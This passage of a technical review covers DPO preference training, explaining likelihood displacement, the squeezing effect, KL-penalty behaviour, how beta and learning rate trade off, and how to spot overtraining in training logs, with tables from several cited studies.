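Much of this shared text carries little information about quality. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 token types made up 55.1% of all answer tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and 85.9% of the tokens that the two answers in a pair had in common. When given only the frequent tokens, a separate reward model matched human raters' preferences on 51.7% of pairs, which is close to chance. When given only the remaining tokens,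 it matched them on 61.4%.

The researchers then left frequent tokens such as "the" and commas out of the DPO margin, while the model still read them as context. This masking made the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers less alike at every checkpoint they measured. With masking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.8%, compared with 49.7% for ordinary DPO. Saini and colleagues don't present masking as a general fix for entanglement. Masking also changes each pair's margin, and therefore its gradient weight, so reduced coupling may not explain the whole gain.

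### Similar internal representations

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced displacement with one prompt and two one-word answers, so it doesn't require long answers or shared wording. After a round of supervised training on the chosen words, each DPO run used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the chosen word's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

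| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no"; "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "maybe", "no", "never" |

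When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the chosen word mostly moved to the same word with different spacing or capitals. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to words with the opposite meaning.

A language model scores each possible next word by summarising the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and comparing it with a fixed list for that word. Suppose one number in each word's list measures agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the hidden embedding in the direction that runs from "Never" to "No", which is towards agreement. Each unit of movement changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1.

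If "No" starts at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, two units of movement leave "No" at 13%, "Never" at 0.1% and "Yes" at 86%. The loss still falls, because the log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2 nats. In a real model, the word lists also change during training, and many more directions are involved.

Razin and colleagues followed whole runs and recorded the lowest probability the chosen answer reached, and their supervised stage had left most of the chosen words with little room to become more likely. This may explain why their results seem to conflict with the sentiment experiment, where the probabilities of one-word answers moved as intended, and with Kim and colleagues' finding that one training step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. When Kim and colleagues took a step on a whole set of pairs at once, many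 chosen answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to similar meanings across answers. Displacement therefore has more than one cause, and a chosen answer that doesn't become less likely at the first step can still do so later.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's hidden embeddings across the chosen answer to get h⁺, and across the rejected answer to get h⁻. The score is

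CHES = h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

This score has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen answer in the gradient analysis, but uses hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test this, the researchers sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by score and trained models on groups of 512. The probability of the chosen answers fell most in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted these changes, so visible similarity is a poor guide to which chosen answers will become less likely.

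### A refusal experiment

The one-word runs are artificial, but Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to make models safer in a realistic setting. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. They marked refusals as preferred over compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties.

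The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. The table shows the share of training requests that each model refused.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Training lowered the probability of the chosen refusals as well as the rejected ones, and some of that probability went to harmful answers. No pair had rewarded compliance over refusal, so the usual effect of one-sided training would have been more refusals.

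Similarity scores helped confirm the cause. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but keeping more caused refusal rates to fall again.

### Squeezing

Another mechanism comes from the softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities adding up to 1. A training step against one output lowers its score and raises the score of each other output in proportion to that other output's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. The table shows the effect of one large step, of size 2, against an output with a probability of 1%.

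| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 87.4% |
| Second | 20% | 9.2% |
| Third | 9% | 3.3% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.04% |

The rejected output's probability could fall by at most one percentage point, but the top output's probability rose by 17. Nearly all of that gain came from the two outputs that the step didn't target.

If the chosen answer competes at the same position and training can adjust each score separately, the push in its favour exactly cancels this redistribution among the other outputs. But after the two answers diverge, the rejected answer's later tokens appear in contexts that the chosen answer never reaches. The redistribution is not cancelled there, and it can affect the chosen answer through the shared weights.

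Ren and Sutherland called this the squeezing effect and showed that it arises even in simple logistic regression. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the analysis, attributes two problems in DPO to this effect: both answers become less likely, and models repeat themselves more.

The damage is greatest when the rejected answer is already very unlikely, which is also when suppressing it further is least useful. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that process images to such answers, which it calls easy negatives. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same gradient weight, however unlikely its rejected answer.

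Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the result in Pythia-410M after five to six passes over Anthropic's preference pairs. They say that both answers gradually become less likely, probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely, and the probability of already unlikely outputs falls disproportionately.

| Output | Change in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −11.90 |
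| Rejected answer | −26.35 |
| Most likely output | +5.85 |
| Rest of the distribution | −24.76 |

The gap between the two answers grew by 14.45 nats, a very good result as measured by the loss, but the chosen answer became about 150,000 times less likely.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model to show how the fall can develop over time. With four prompts and ten possible answers, the chosen answers' probability rose early in training and declined later, while answers that appeared in no pair gained probability. The paper describes the lost probability as dispersing at random among unseen answers. The Pythia measurements suggest that it moves to a narrower set of answers, because the most likely output gained probability while a sample of unrelated answers lost 27.55 nats, more than the rejected answers did.

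The effect varies widely. On the same pairs, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. The two models are about the same size, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

Mouiche and Bahi reduced squeezing by weakening the push against rejected answers that had already become unlikely. Their gate multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the answer's typical token probability drops below about 10%. With the gate, the chosen answer's log-probability in Pythia-410M rose by 1.17 nats, and that of unrelated answers fell by only 1.42. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by 8.48 nats, compared with 14.45 without the gate, so the run with the largest gap was not the best one.

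The gate also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps the pair's gradient weight higher, so training favours the chosen answer for longer. The improvement therefore can't all be credited to less squeezing. AI judges preferred the gated models in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons with ungated ones, but the test used only 30 prompts.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent it

DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty over every possible answer, which should discourage large shifts in probability. But Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes in probability only for answers in the dataset.

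Let t be an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. Each answer adds its reference probability times t log t to the KL penalty. The factor t log t is zero at t = 1 and lowest, about −0.37, at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. Across all answers, the negative terms can't outweigh the positive ones, because any probability taken from one answer must go to another. If the penalty covers only the stored answers, cutting all of them to about 37% of their reference probability makes the penalty negative, which improves the objective.

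Pipano and colleagues prove that the best solution to this narrower objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, a fall of at least 1 nat in log-probability. The proof assumes that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, which is easy to satisfy when the dataset has only two answers per prompt. Both objectives lead to the same loss, so the result shows that DPO permits displacement, but not that every run will produce it.

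Replacing t log t with a function whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above removes this incentive. The paper calls such functions displacement-resistant and builds a loss, SquaredPO, from one of them, (log t)²/2. SquaredPO effectively divides β by t separately for each answer. At β = 0.1, a chosen answer that has lost 1 nat subtracts 0.27 from the margin instead of 0.1. A rejected answer that has lost 3 nats adds 6.0 instead of 0.3, so the pair's gradient nearly vanishes before the rejected answer can collapse.

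SquaredPO also limits how far it pushes up the chosen answer, whose contribution to the margin peaks once it has gained 1 nat and then declines. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, Pipano and colleagues report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

### When the fall does harm

Researchers disagree about how much it matters when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as when "Yes" gives way to "yes", and catastrophic when they are much worse, as when a refusal gives way to harmful instructions. They don't claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and suggest that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there.

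*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) goes further and argues that open-ended tasks require making both answers less likely, so that the model can find better ones outside the dataset, while a drop in the chosen answer's likelihood matters more in mathematics and code. The paper tests two ways of adding soft labels, which record how strongly a judge prefers one answer, to DPO. Conservative DPO (cDPO) stops widening the gap between two answers once it matches the label. Geometric DPO (GDPO) shrinks a pair's margin when the preference is weak. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of a larger model, PaLM 2-L.

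| Training | Everyday plans | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47.74% | 62.60% |
| DPO | 83.16% | 86.21% |
| cDPO | 75.96% | 83.28% |
| GDPO | 85.48% | 88.90% |

DPO made both the chosen and rejected answers much less likely but still far outperformed supervised training. cDPO reduced their likelihood less and did worse than DPO. These results are good evidence that output can improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely. They are weaker evidence that the chosen answer must become less likely for output to improve, because the methods also differ in other ways, and GDPO did best while limiting how much the gap between the two answers grew.

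In mathematics and code, developers have clear reasons to keep the chosen answer likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues point out that it is often a human demonstration or a stronger model's solution, which developers want the model to reproduce. In ordinary RLHF data, both answers may come from a half-trained model, and it is unclear whether either should become more likely. A mathematics problem also has fewer acceptable answers than a request for a holiday plan, so probability taken from the chosen answer is more likely to go to a wrong one.

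Direct evidence from mathematics is mixed. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The chosen answers came from either the model being trained or the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected answers came from either the model being trained or Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
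|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own answers worked best, and their rejected answers also lost probability most slowly. Using rejected answers from outside the model lowered the 13B model's score below its starting point. But the 33B model improved even when both answers came from outside. The pairs also differed in content, so the comparison can't show that displacement caused the lower scores.

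Training on a model's own answers isn't always safer. The pairs in the refusal experiment also came from the models themselves, and refusal rates still collapsed. Sampling from the model reduces the chance that the rejected answer starts with a low probability, which limits squeezing, but it can also produce two nearly identical answers. On this evidence, the best pairs contain two clearly different answers that the model is reasonably likely to produce.

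### Displacement without reversal, and reversal without displacement

Razin and colleagues note that a displaced chosen answer often remains more likely than the rejected one, as it did in their experiments. Displacement is therefore separate from the failure that Chen and colleagues studied, in which DPO leaves pairs in the wrong order. A model can rank every training pair correctly and still generate worse answers, because probability can shift to answers that aren't in any pair.

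Type B pairs can also flip without displacement. In the two-feature example from the previous section, they would still flip if the gain on type A pairs came entirely from their chosen answers becoming more likely.

The two problems therefore need separate checks and remedies. The chosen answer's own reward in a training log can reveal displacement, but it gives no information about opposed pairs missing from the data. Likewise, adding a loss term that keeps the chosen answer likely doesn't teach a model when to give way if it was trained only to hold firm.

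## How training length and strength trade off

Reversal and displacement both depend on how far training pushes the model. Developers control this through the number of preference pairs, the number of passes over them (epochs), the number of pairs in each update, the learning rate, and β. Two runs can match on one setting and differ widely on the rest, so a rule such as "one epoch is enough" holds only for a particular combination of settings.

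### Updates, passes and the learning rate

The number of updates is the number of pairs times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. With batches of 100, one pass over 100,000 pairs and five passes over 20,000 pairs both take 1,000 updates. But in five passes the model sees every pair five times and has more chance to memorise it, while the single pass gives it 80,000 more pairs to learn from. The data-size experiment by Tan and colleagues changed both quantities together.

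The learning rate multiplies every update. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, halving the rate and doubling the number of updates moves the model about as far. Most runs also lower the rate during training, often along a cosine curve that ends near zero. Halfway through such a schedule, a two-epoch run has already used about 82% of its total learning rate (the sum of the rates over all its updates). A finished one-epoch run with the same peak rate would use only 50% of that total, so the midpoint of the longer run is a poor substitute for it. Studies that track one long run and find that performance peaks partway through therefore don't show exactly how a shorter run would have ended.

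### Two effects of β

β determines how large a gap satisfies the loss. A margin of 2 takes a gain of 20 nats at β = 0.1 but 200 nats at β = 0.01, so a smaller β lets the loss keep pushing for much longer.

But β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a smaller β makes each update smaller. The table combines the two effects in the "push", which is β times the gradient weight and measures how strongly the loss acts to widen the gap.

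| Gain so far (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 | Push at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0500 | 0.500 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.0119 | 0.450 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0007 | 0.378 | 0.0038 |
| 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.119 | 0.0012 |

Whether β = 0.1 or β = 0.01 moves the model further depends on how long the run lasts. At the start, the push is ten times as strong with β = 0.1, but after a gain of about 31 nats it is stronger with β = 0.01. For a single pair trained alone by plain gradient descent, gaining 20 nats takes five times as much training at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1, but gaining 100 nats takes only about an eightieth as much.

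Kruzhilov (2026) measured this in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference pairs, with 14 values of β. All runs used plain gradient descent, the same learning rate and six epochs. The table shows six of the β values. Each row gives results from the epoch with the best validation score, and every row except the last is an average of two to five runs.

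| β | Average gain (nats) | Average margin | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 0.001 | 28.1 | 0.028 | 0.353 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.75 | 0.540 |
| 0.04 | 29.4 | 1.18 | 0.130 |
| 0.2 | 14.9 | 2.98 | 0.019 |

In the table, KL divergence peaks at a β of about 0.0025 to 0.003. It would fall steadily as β rises if β only controlled how close the model stays to the reference. The runs at the two ends of the table gained similar amounts for opposite reasons. At β = 0.0005, the average margin was close to zero, so the gradient weight was almost as high as at the start, but the updates were too small to raise the margin much. At β = 0.2, the average margin was about 3, where the gradient weight is only 0.05, so the loss was causing little further change.

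Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively ends once the push falls below a threshold τ. The gain at that point is

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is at or below 2τ, the push starts at or below the threshold and the pair makes no progress. The gain is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks as β rises further. With a threshold of about 0.0006, the formula puts the peak at roughly the right β but predicts gains about three times as large as the measured averages. The threshold was estimated from the same runs, so the match supports the shape of the curve but doesn't independently test it.

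The threshold represents everything that ends training in practice, including noise in the updates, the falling learning rate and the limited number of steps. In this model, doubling the learning rate halves τ, which also halves the β at which the peak occurs. The β that moves the trained model furthest therefore depends on the learning rate and is not fixed by DPO itself.

Most developers would not see this peak, because they train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam rescales each update by recent gradient size, which cancels the factor of β. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation works well across the usual range of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, and fails only for extremely small values. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, models with β of one millionth or less stayed near the reference, while β = 0.001 produced clear learning. With Adam and ordinary settings, a smaller β therefore generally lets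 the model move further, as the theory suggests.

To separate the two effects without relying on the optimiser, Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant. This leaves the best solution unchanged but makes the initial push 1/2 at every β, so the learning rate alone sets the size of the first steps. With plain gradient descent and a suitably rescaled learning rate, models trained on the new loss performed about as well as those trained on the old one. The change makes β and the learning rate easier to tune separately and isn't meant to improve the best achievable result. In IPO, the squared-error alternative to DPO, the initial push is 1/β, so lowering β makes the first updates larger, whereas in DPO it makes them smaller.

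### Runs with the same loss and different results

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. Increasing the gap by 100 nats at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as increasing it by 50 nats at β = 0.02. Two runs can therefore log the same loss even though one has moved much further from the reference model.

Kruzhilov produced such a pair of runs on UltraFeedback by doubling β and halving the learning rate. Both runs lasted six epochs and used plain gradient descent, so their first updates were the same size. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, with another Qwen model comparing the answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. All figures are averages over four runs.

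| β | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL divergence per token | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5210 | 0.814 | 48.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.5219 | 0.278 | 62.4% |

The validation losses differ by less than 0.001, but the run with the smaller β ended almost three times as far from the reference, and its win rate was nearly 14 percentage points lower. It also did slightly worse on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, so the judge's preferences probably don't explain the whole gap. Since the run with the larger β did better after training on the same data, the smaller-β run fits the definition of overtraining.

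Most of the difference in KL divergence between the two runs appeared early. After half an epoch, the stronger run (β = 0.01) had a KL divergence of 0.466 per token, already above the 0.278 that the weaker run (β = 0.02) reached after six epochs. Training the stronger run for one epoch instead of six would not have brought its KL divergence down to the weaker run's level.

In similar comparisons on other data, runs with similar validation losses also differed in KL divergence. On HelpSteer3, runs with β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 had nearly equal validation losses but a tenfold difference in KL divergence. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, the losses matched less closely, and KL divergence differed by a factor of two to three. Keeping the product of β and the learning rate constant doesn't guarantee matching loss curves, because the gradients change as the model's parameters change.

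### Win rate against KL divergence

In a 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues measured how win rate changes as models move away from the reference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They trained each model size with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches a target. For each combination of size and method, they tried seven values of β and trained for one epoch. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

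Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In runs that allowed a large KL divergence, win rates peaked after only about 25% of the data, then declined as KL divergence kept growing. None of these runs had used any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline.

The best checkpoint came a quarter of the way through the data, or after about 180 updates at a batch size of 128. This was soon after the learning rate reached its full value at 150 updates. With only four intermediate checkpoints saved per run, the exact peak is uncertain, but an evaluation at the end of the epoch would have missed it by hundreds of updates.

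Model size also mattered. Under the same settings, the 1B model reached much higher KL divergence and began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. These models are small by current standards, so much larger ones may peak at a different point.

Unlike Kruzhilov's runs, those of Rafailov and colleagues showed a clear relationship between β and the final KL divergence. The difference is probably due to the optimiser, since Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, which rescales updates much as Adam does.

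They fitted their results with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve is

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data, and win rate stands in for the reward R. This had about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this particular formula.

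Gentler training, such as stopping early, can limit how far a model moves from the reference model and still leave it heavily dependent on length. Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well the length of a generated summary predicted its log-ratio, which measures how much more probable the summary is under the trained model than under the reference model. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and in runs with less KL divergence. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or limited room to move away from the reference model. This agrees with the two-feature example, where a strong shared disposition dominates early in training and the context feature catches up later.

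*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested the pattern on a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, with two epochs of Reddit summarisation and β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The same larger reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so any decline in win rate can't come from a disagreement between the labels and the judge. Such a disagreement is a possible explanation when humans label the pairs and GPT-4 evaluates the summaries.

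At β = 0.01, most of the methods tested still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as KL divergence rose. These included methods designed to reduce over-optimisation, such as adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers or penalising length.

At β = 0.1, Nguyen and colleagues' method moved further from the reference model than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate, so the others could have moved further without harm. At β = 0.01, its KL divergence levelled off at about 30 nats, far below that of the other methods. Its win rate kept improving or held steady in the second epoch. The same KL divergence can therefore accompany better or worse answers, depending on what the model has changed.

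Their explanation for the decline starts from an approximation to the DPO loss that holds when Δ is small:

loss ≈ 0.693 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term penalises large changes. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 weakens the reward tenfold and the penalty a hundredfold, so the penalty is ten times weaker relative to the reward.

The squared term also acts as a KL penalty only while the answers in the stored pairs resemble what the model currently writes. Those answers usually come from the reference model or another source. As training moves the model away from them, the term no longer tracks KL divergence properly and can push down the probability of both answers in a pair. In a toy problem with four possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues found that at small β the squared term's gradient could point against the gradient of the true KL penalty.

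### Why no single stopping point suits every pair

A win rate averages over many prompts, so the checkpoint with the best average may be too late for some pairs and too early for others. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* makes this argument with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed probability regardless of context or order.

Suppose such a model has a vocabulary of 20 words, all equally likely at first, and every answer has ten different words. The two answers share nine words in a near-identical pair and none in a distinct pair. The table shows the results of training a separate copy of the model on each pair with β = 0.1. The amount of training is in arbitrary units, and the other figures are changes in nats.

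| Training | Near-identical: gap | Near-identical: chosen answer | Distinct: gap | Distinct: chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +7.9 | +3.2 |
| 2 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +13.1 | +4.5 |
| 4 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +19.5 | +5.6 |
| 8 | +6.6 | −4.9 | +26.6 | +6.3 |
| 20 | +13.1 | −29.1 | +36.2 | +6.7 |

In the near-identical pair, only one word distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, so training keeps making that word more likely and the nine shared words less likely. The chosen answer becomes slightly more likely at first, then far less likely. By 20 units, about 77% of the model's answers are the distinguishing word repeated ten times. This doesn't happen with the distinct pair, because all ten words in its chosen answer become more likely together.

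The best stopping point for the near-identical pair's chosen answer is about 2 units. By then, the distinct pair's chosen answer has gained only 4.5 of the 6.9 nats it could eventually gain. Further training damages the near-identical pair, but at 8 units the loss still gives it five times the gradient weight of the distinct pair, because its gap has grown more slowly.

The paper proves that, in a bag-of-words model, DPO steadily lowers an upper limit on the chosen answer's probability and shifts probability towards answers made up of the words that most distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. The chosen answer's probability can still rise at first, as it does here, because the proof concerns only the upper limit. Real language models use context and can learn to change one word without repeating it everywhere, so the example exaggerates the damage. But it agrees with the experiments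 of Razin and colleagues, where chosen answers lost the most probability when the two answers in a pair had similar internal representations.

Opposed pairs can require longer training. In a mix like the earlier 90/10 example, a developer who stops early to protect near-identical pairs could stop just when performance on the minority pairs is lowest.

Changing β does not remove the problem. In a toy experiment with a small neural network and a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues saw probability move to sequences outside the pair at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

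### Published settings and longer runs

Li and colleagues trained Bilibili's 1.9B model cautiously with DPO, making one pass over more than 100,000 pairs with β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of one millionth, a tenth of the rate in supervised fine-tuning. DPO improved the model's writing and its answers to open-ended questions, helped slightly with following instructions, and left knowledge and reasoning about the same. The recipe worked, but the report doesn't compare other training lengths or values of β, so it doesn't show whether this was the best choice.

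LLM-jp made two passes over its data, but at its β of 0.5 the loss levels off after a much smaller gain. The number of passes alone therefore isn't enough to tell which recipe moves the model further.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* tests a much wider range of β values in its summarisation experiments, from 0.01 to 100, and uses validation data to choose among them. Each run made 10,000 updates of 16 examples on 30,000 pairs, or more than five passes through the data. Choosing a checkpoint by validation makes a long schedule less risky, provided that the validation set includes the behaviours that training might damage.

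A good β for one dataset may not suit another. Kruzhilov points out that β in the DPO loss is the ratio of the KL penalty's strength to the noise in raters' choices. The loss can't separate the two. If raters are less consistent, the same β corresponds to a stronger KL penalty, assuming the rewards are on the same scale.

Values of β aren't comparable between methods either. SimPO and the adaptive method that Deng and colleagues built on it use the average log-probability per token, so for two answers of 400 tokens, a β of 3 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 3/400, or 0.0075. These methods have no reference model, so β applies to the whole current gap rather than only to the change since training began. A β of 3 would be extremely restrictive in DPO, but in these methods, with 400-token answers, each nat of difference adds less than a tenth as much to the margin as it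 does in DPO at β = 0.1.

Several long runs have produced good models. Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback run with β = 0.02 had its lowest validation loss after the sixth epoch and a much higher win rate than the run with β = 0.01. Balanced training also worked well over five epochs in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' smaller persuasion models, and over ten in the value-conflict experiments. These results show that many epochs need not ruin a model, but none of the studies reports how the same runs scored after one epoch, so we can't tell whether the later epochs helped.

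The Pythia run that Chen and colleagues followed provides more direct evidence that later passes can have some benefit. Those passes corrected many of the misordered training pairs, but the win rate had already started to fall by then.

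## How to detect overtraining during a run

In most experiments so far, researchers found the damage only by testing something that ordinary training logs don't include. The log is still worth reading because it takes no extra work to produce and one part of it can give a useful warning.

### What the training log contains

A DPO log usually contains the loss, the margin, the reward accuracy, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss and the reward accuracy both depend on the margins, so an improvement in all three is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

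All three metrics can improve while the model gets worse. They don't reveal likelihood displacement. They are averages, so gains on a common kind of pair can outweigh losses on a rare one. They are also computed on stored answers, and a model can keep widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers in that set while the answers it generates get worse.

The log-probabilities are more informative because they show how each answer moved. For each stored answer y, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) tracks log π_t(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), the change in log-probability from the start of training to checkpoint t. Multiplying this change by β gives the answer's reward, which many training libraries log separately for chosen and rejected answers. A negative average reward on the chosen answers means likelihood displacement.

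A run can fail even when its loss falls quickly. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained AI agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. By the fourth step, one DPO run had a loss of 0.44, compared with 0.65 for a control run. The paper describes the run with the lower loss as the arm that "stops writing", which presumably means the agent stopped making changes such as bookings and cancellations.

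### How a rising average hides a falling group

Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 pairs from training, 900 of type A and 100 of the opposed type B, and measures ranking accuracy at two checkpoints.

| Group | Pairs | Correct at earlier checkpoint | Correct at later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 720 (80%) | 828 (92%) |
| B | 100 | 70 (70%) | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 790 (79.0%) | 868 (86.8%) |

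Total accuracy rises by 7.8 points, although the model now gets most of the B pairs wrong. Even if it got every B pair wrong, the total would be 82.8%, which is still higher than at the earlier checkpoint. Given these changes in each group, the total would fall only if B made up more than 29% of the pairs. The plain average of the two group accuracies falls from 75% to 66%, and is a better summary if both behaviours matter equally.

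The average loss can hide the same decline. If A's margins grow from 1 to 3 while B's drop from 0.5 to −1, the average loss over this 90/10 mix still falls from 0.33 to 0.18.

A 30-point drop in B is too large to be chance, but a 5-point drop might not be. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points when measured on 100 pairs, and 2.5 points when measured on 400. The held-out set therefore needs plenty of pairs for the rarer behaviour, even if the training data has few.

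Developers can count flips in each direction, as Chen and colleagues did, to detect changes that cancel out in overall accuracy. If B's accuracy stays at 70%, no pairs may have flipped, or 15 may have flipped each way. Developers can also group pairs by length, topic or difficulty, as in the DA-DPO experiments.

### The chosen answer's reward in a tool-calling agent

In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) compared these log figures with how well the trained models performed. Qwen3.5-9B handled 375 τ²-bench tasks for airline, retail, telecom and banking customers, with a planning aid to guide its choice of tools. Tang made 161 preference pairs by finding the point where successful and failed attempts at the same task diverged. In each pair, the successful attempt's next action was the chosen answer and the failed attempt's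 was the rejected one.

Tang trained 16 DPO configurations that varied in β, learning rate and number of steps, and published the log figures for three of them. In the table below, the rejected reward is the chosen reward minus the margin.

| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | −2.80 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best overall score |
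| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | −4.21 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | −6.21 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Catastrophic forgetting in airline and retail |

The configuration with catastrophic forgetting had both the largest margin and the highest accuracy, so anyone choosing by either figure would have picked it. Tang found that a positive chosen reward was the most useful guide across the 16 configurations. Configurations with a positive value improved the agent's score, while those with a negative value made the model lose abilities it had before.

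The first two rows differ only in the number of steps, so they are fairly direct evidence of overtraining. With a batch size of eight, 100 steps is about five passes over the pairs and 150 is more than seven. The extra passes widened the margin by 1.1 and made the chosen actions less likely than they had been before training.

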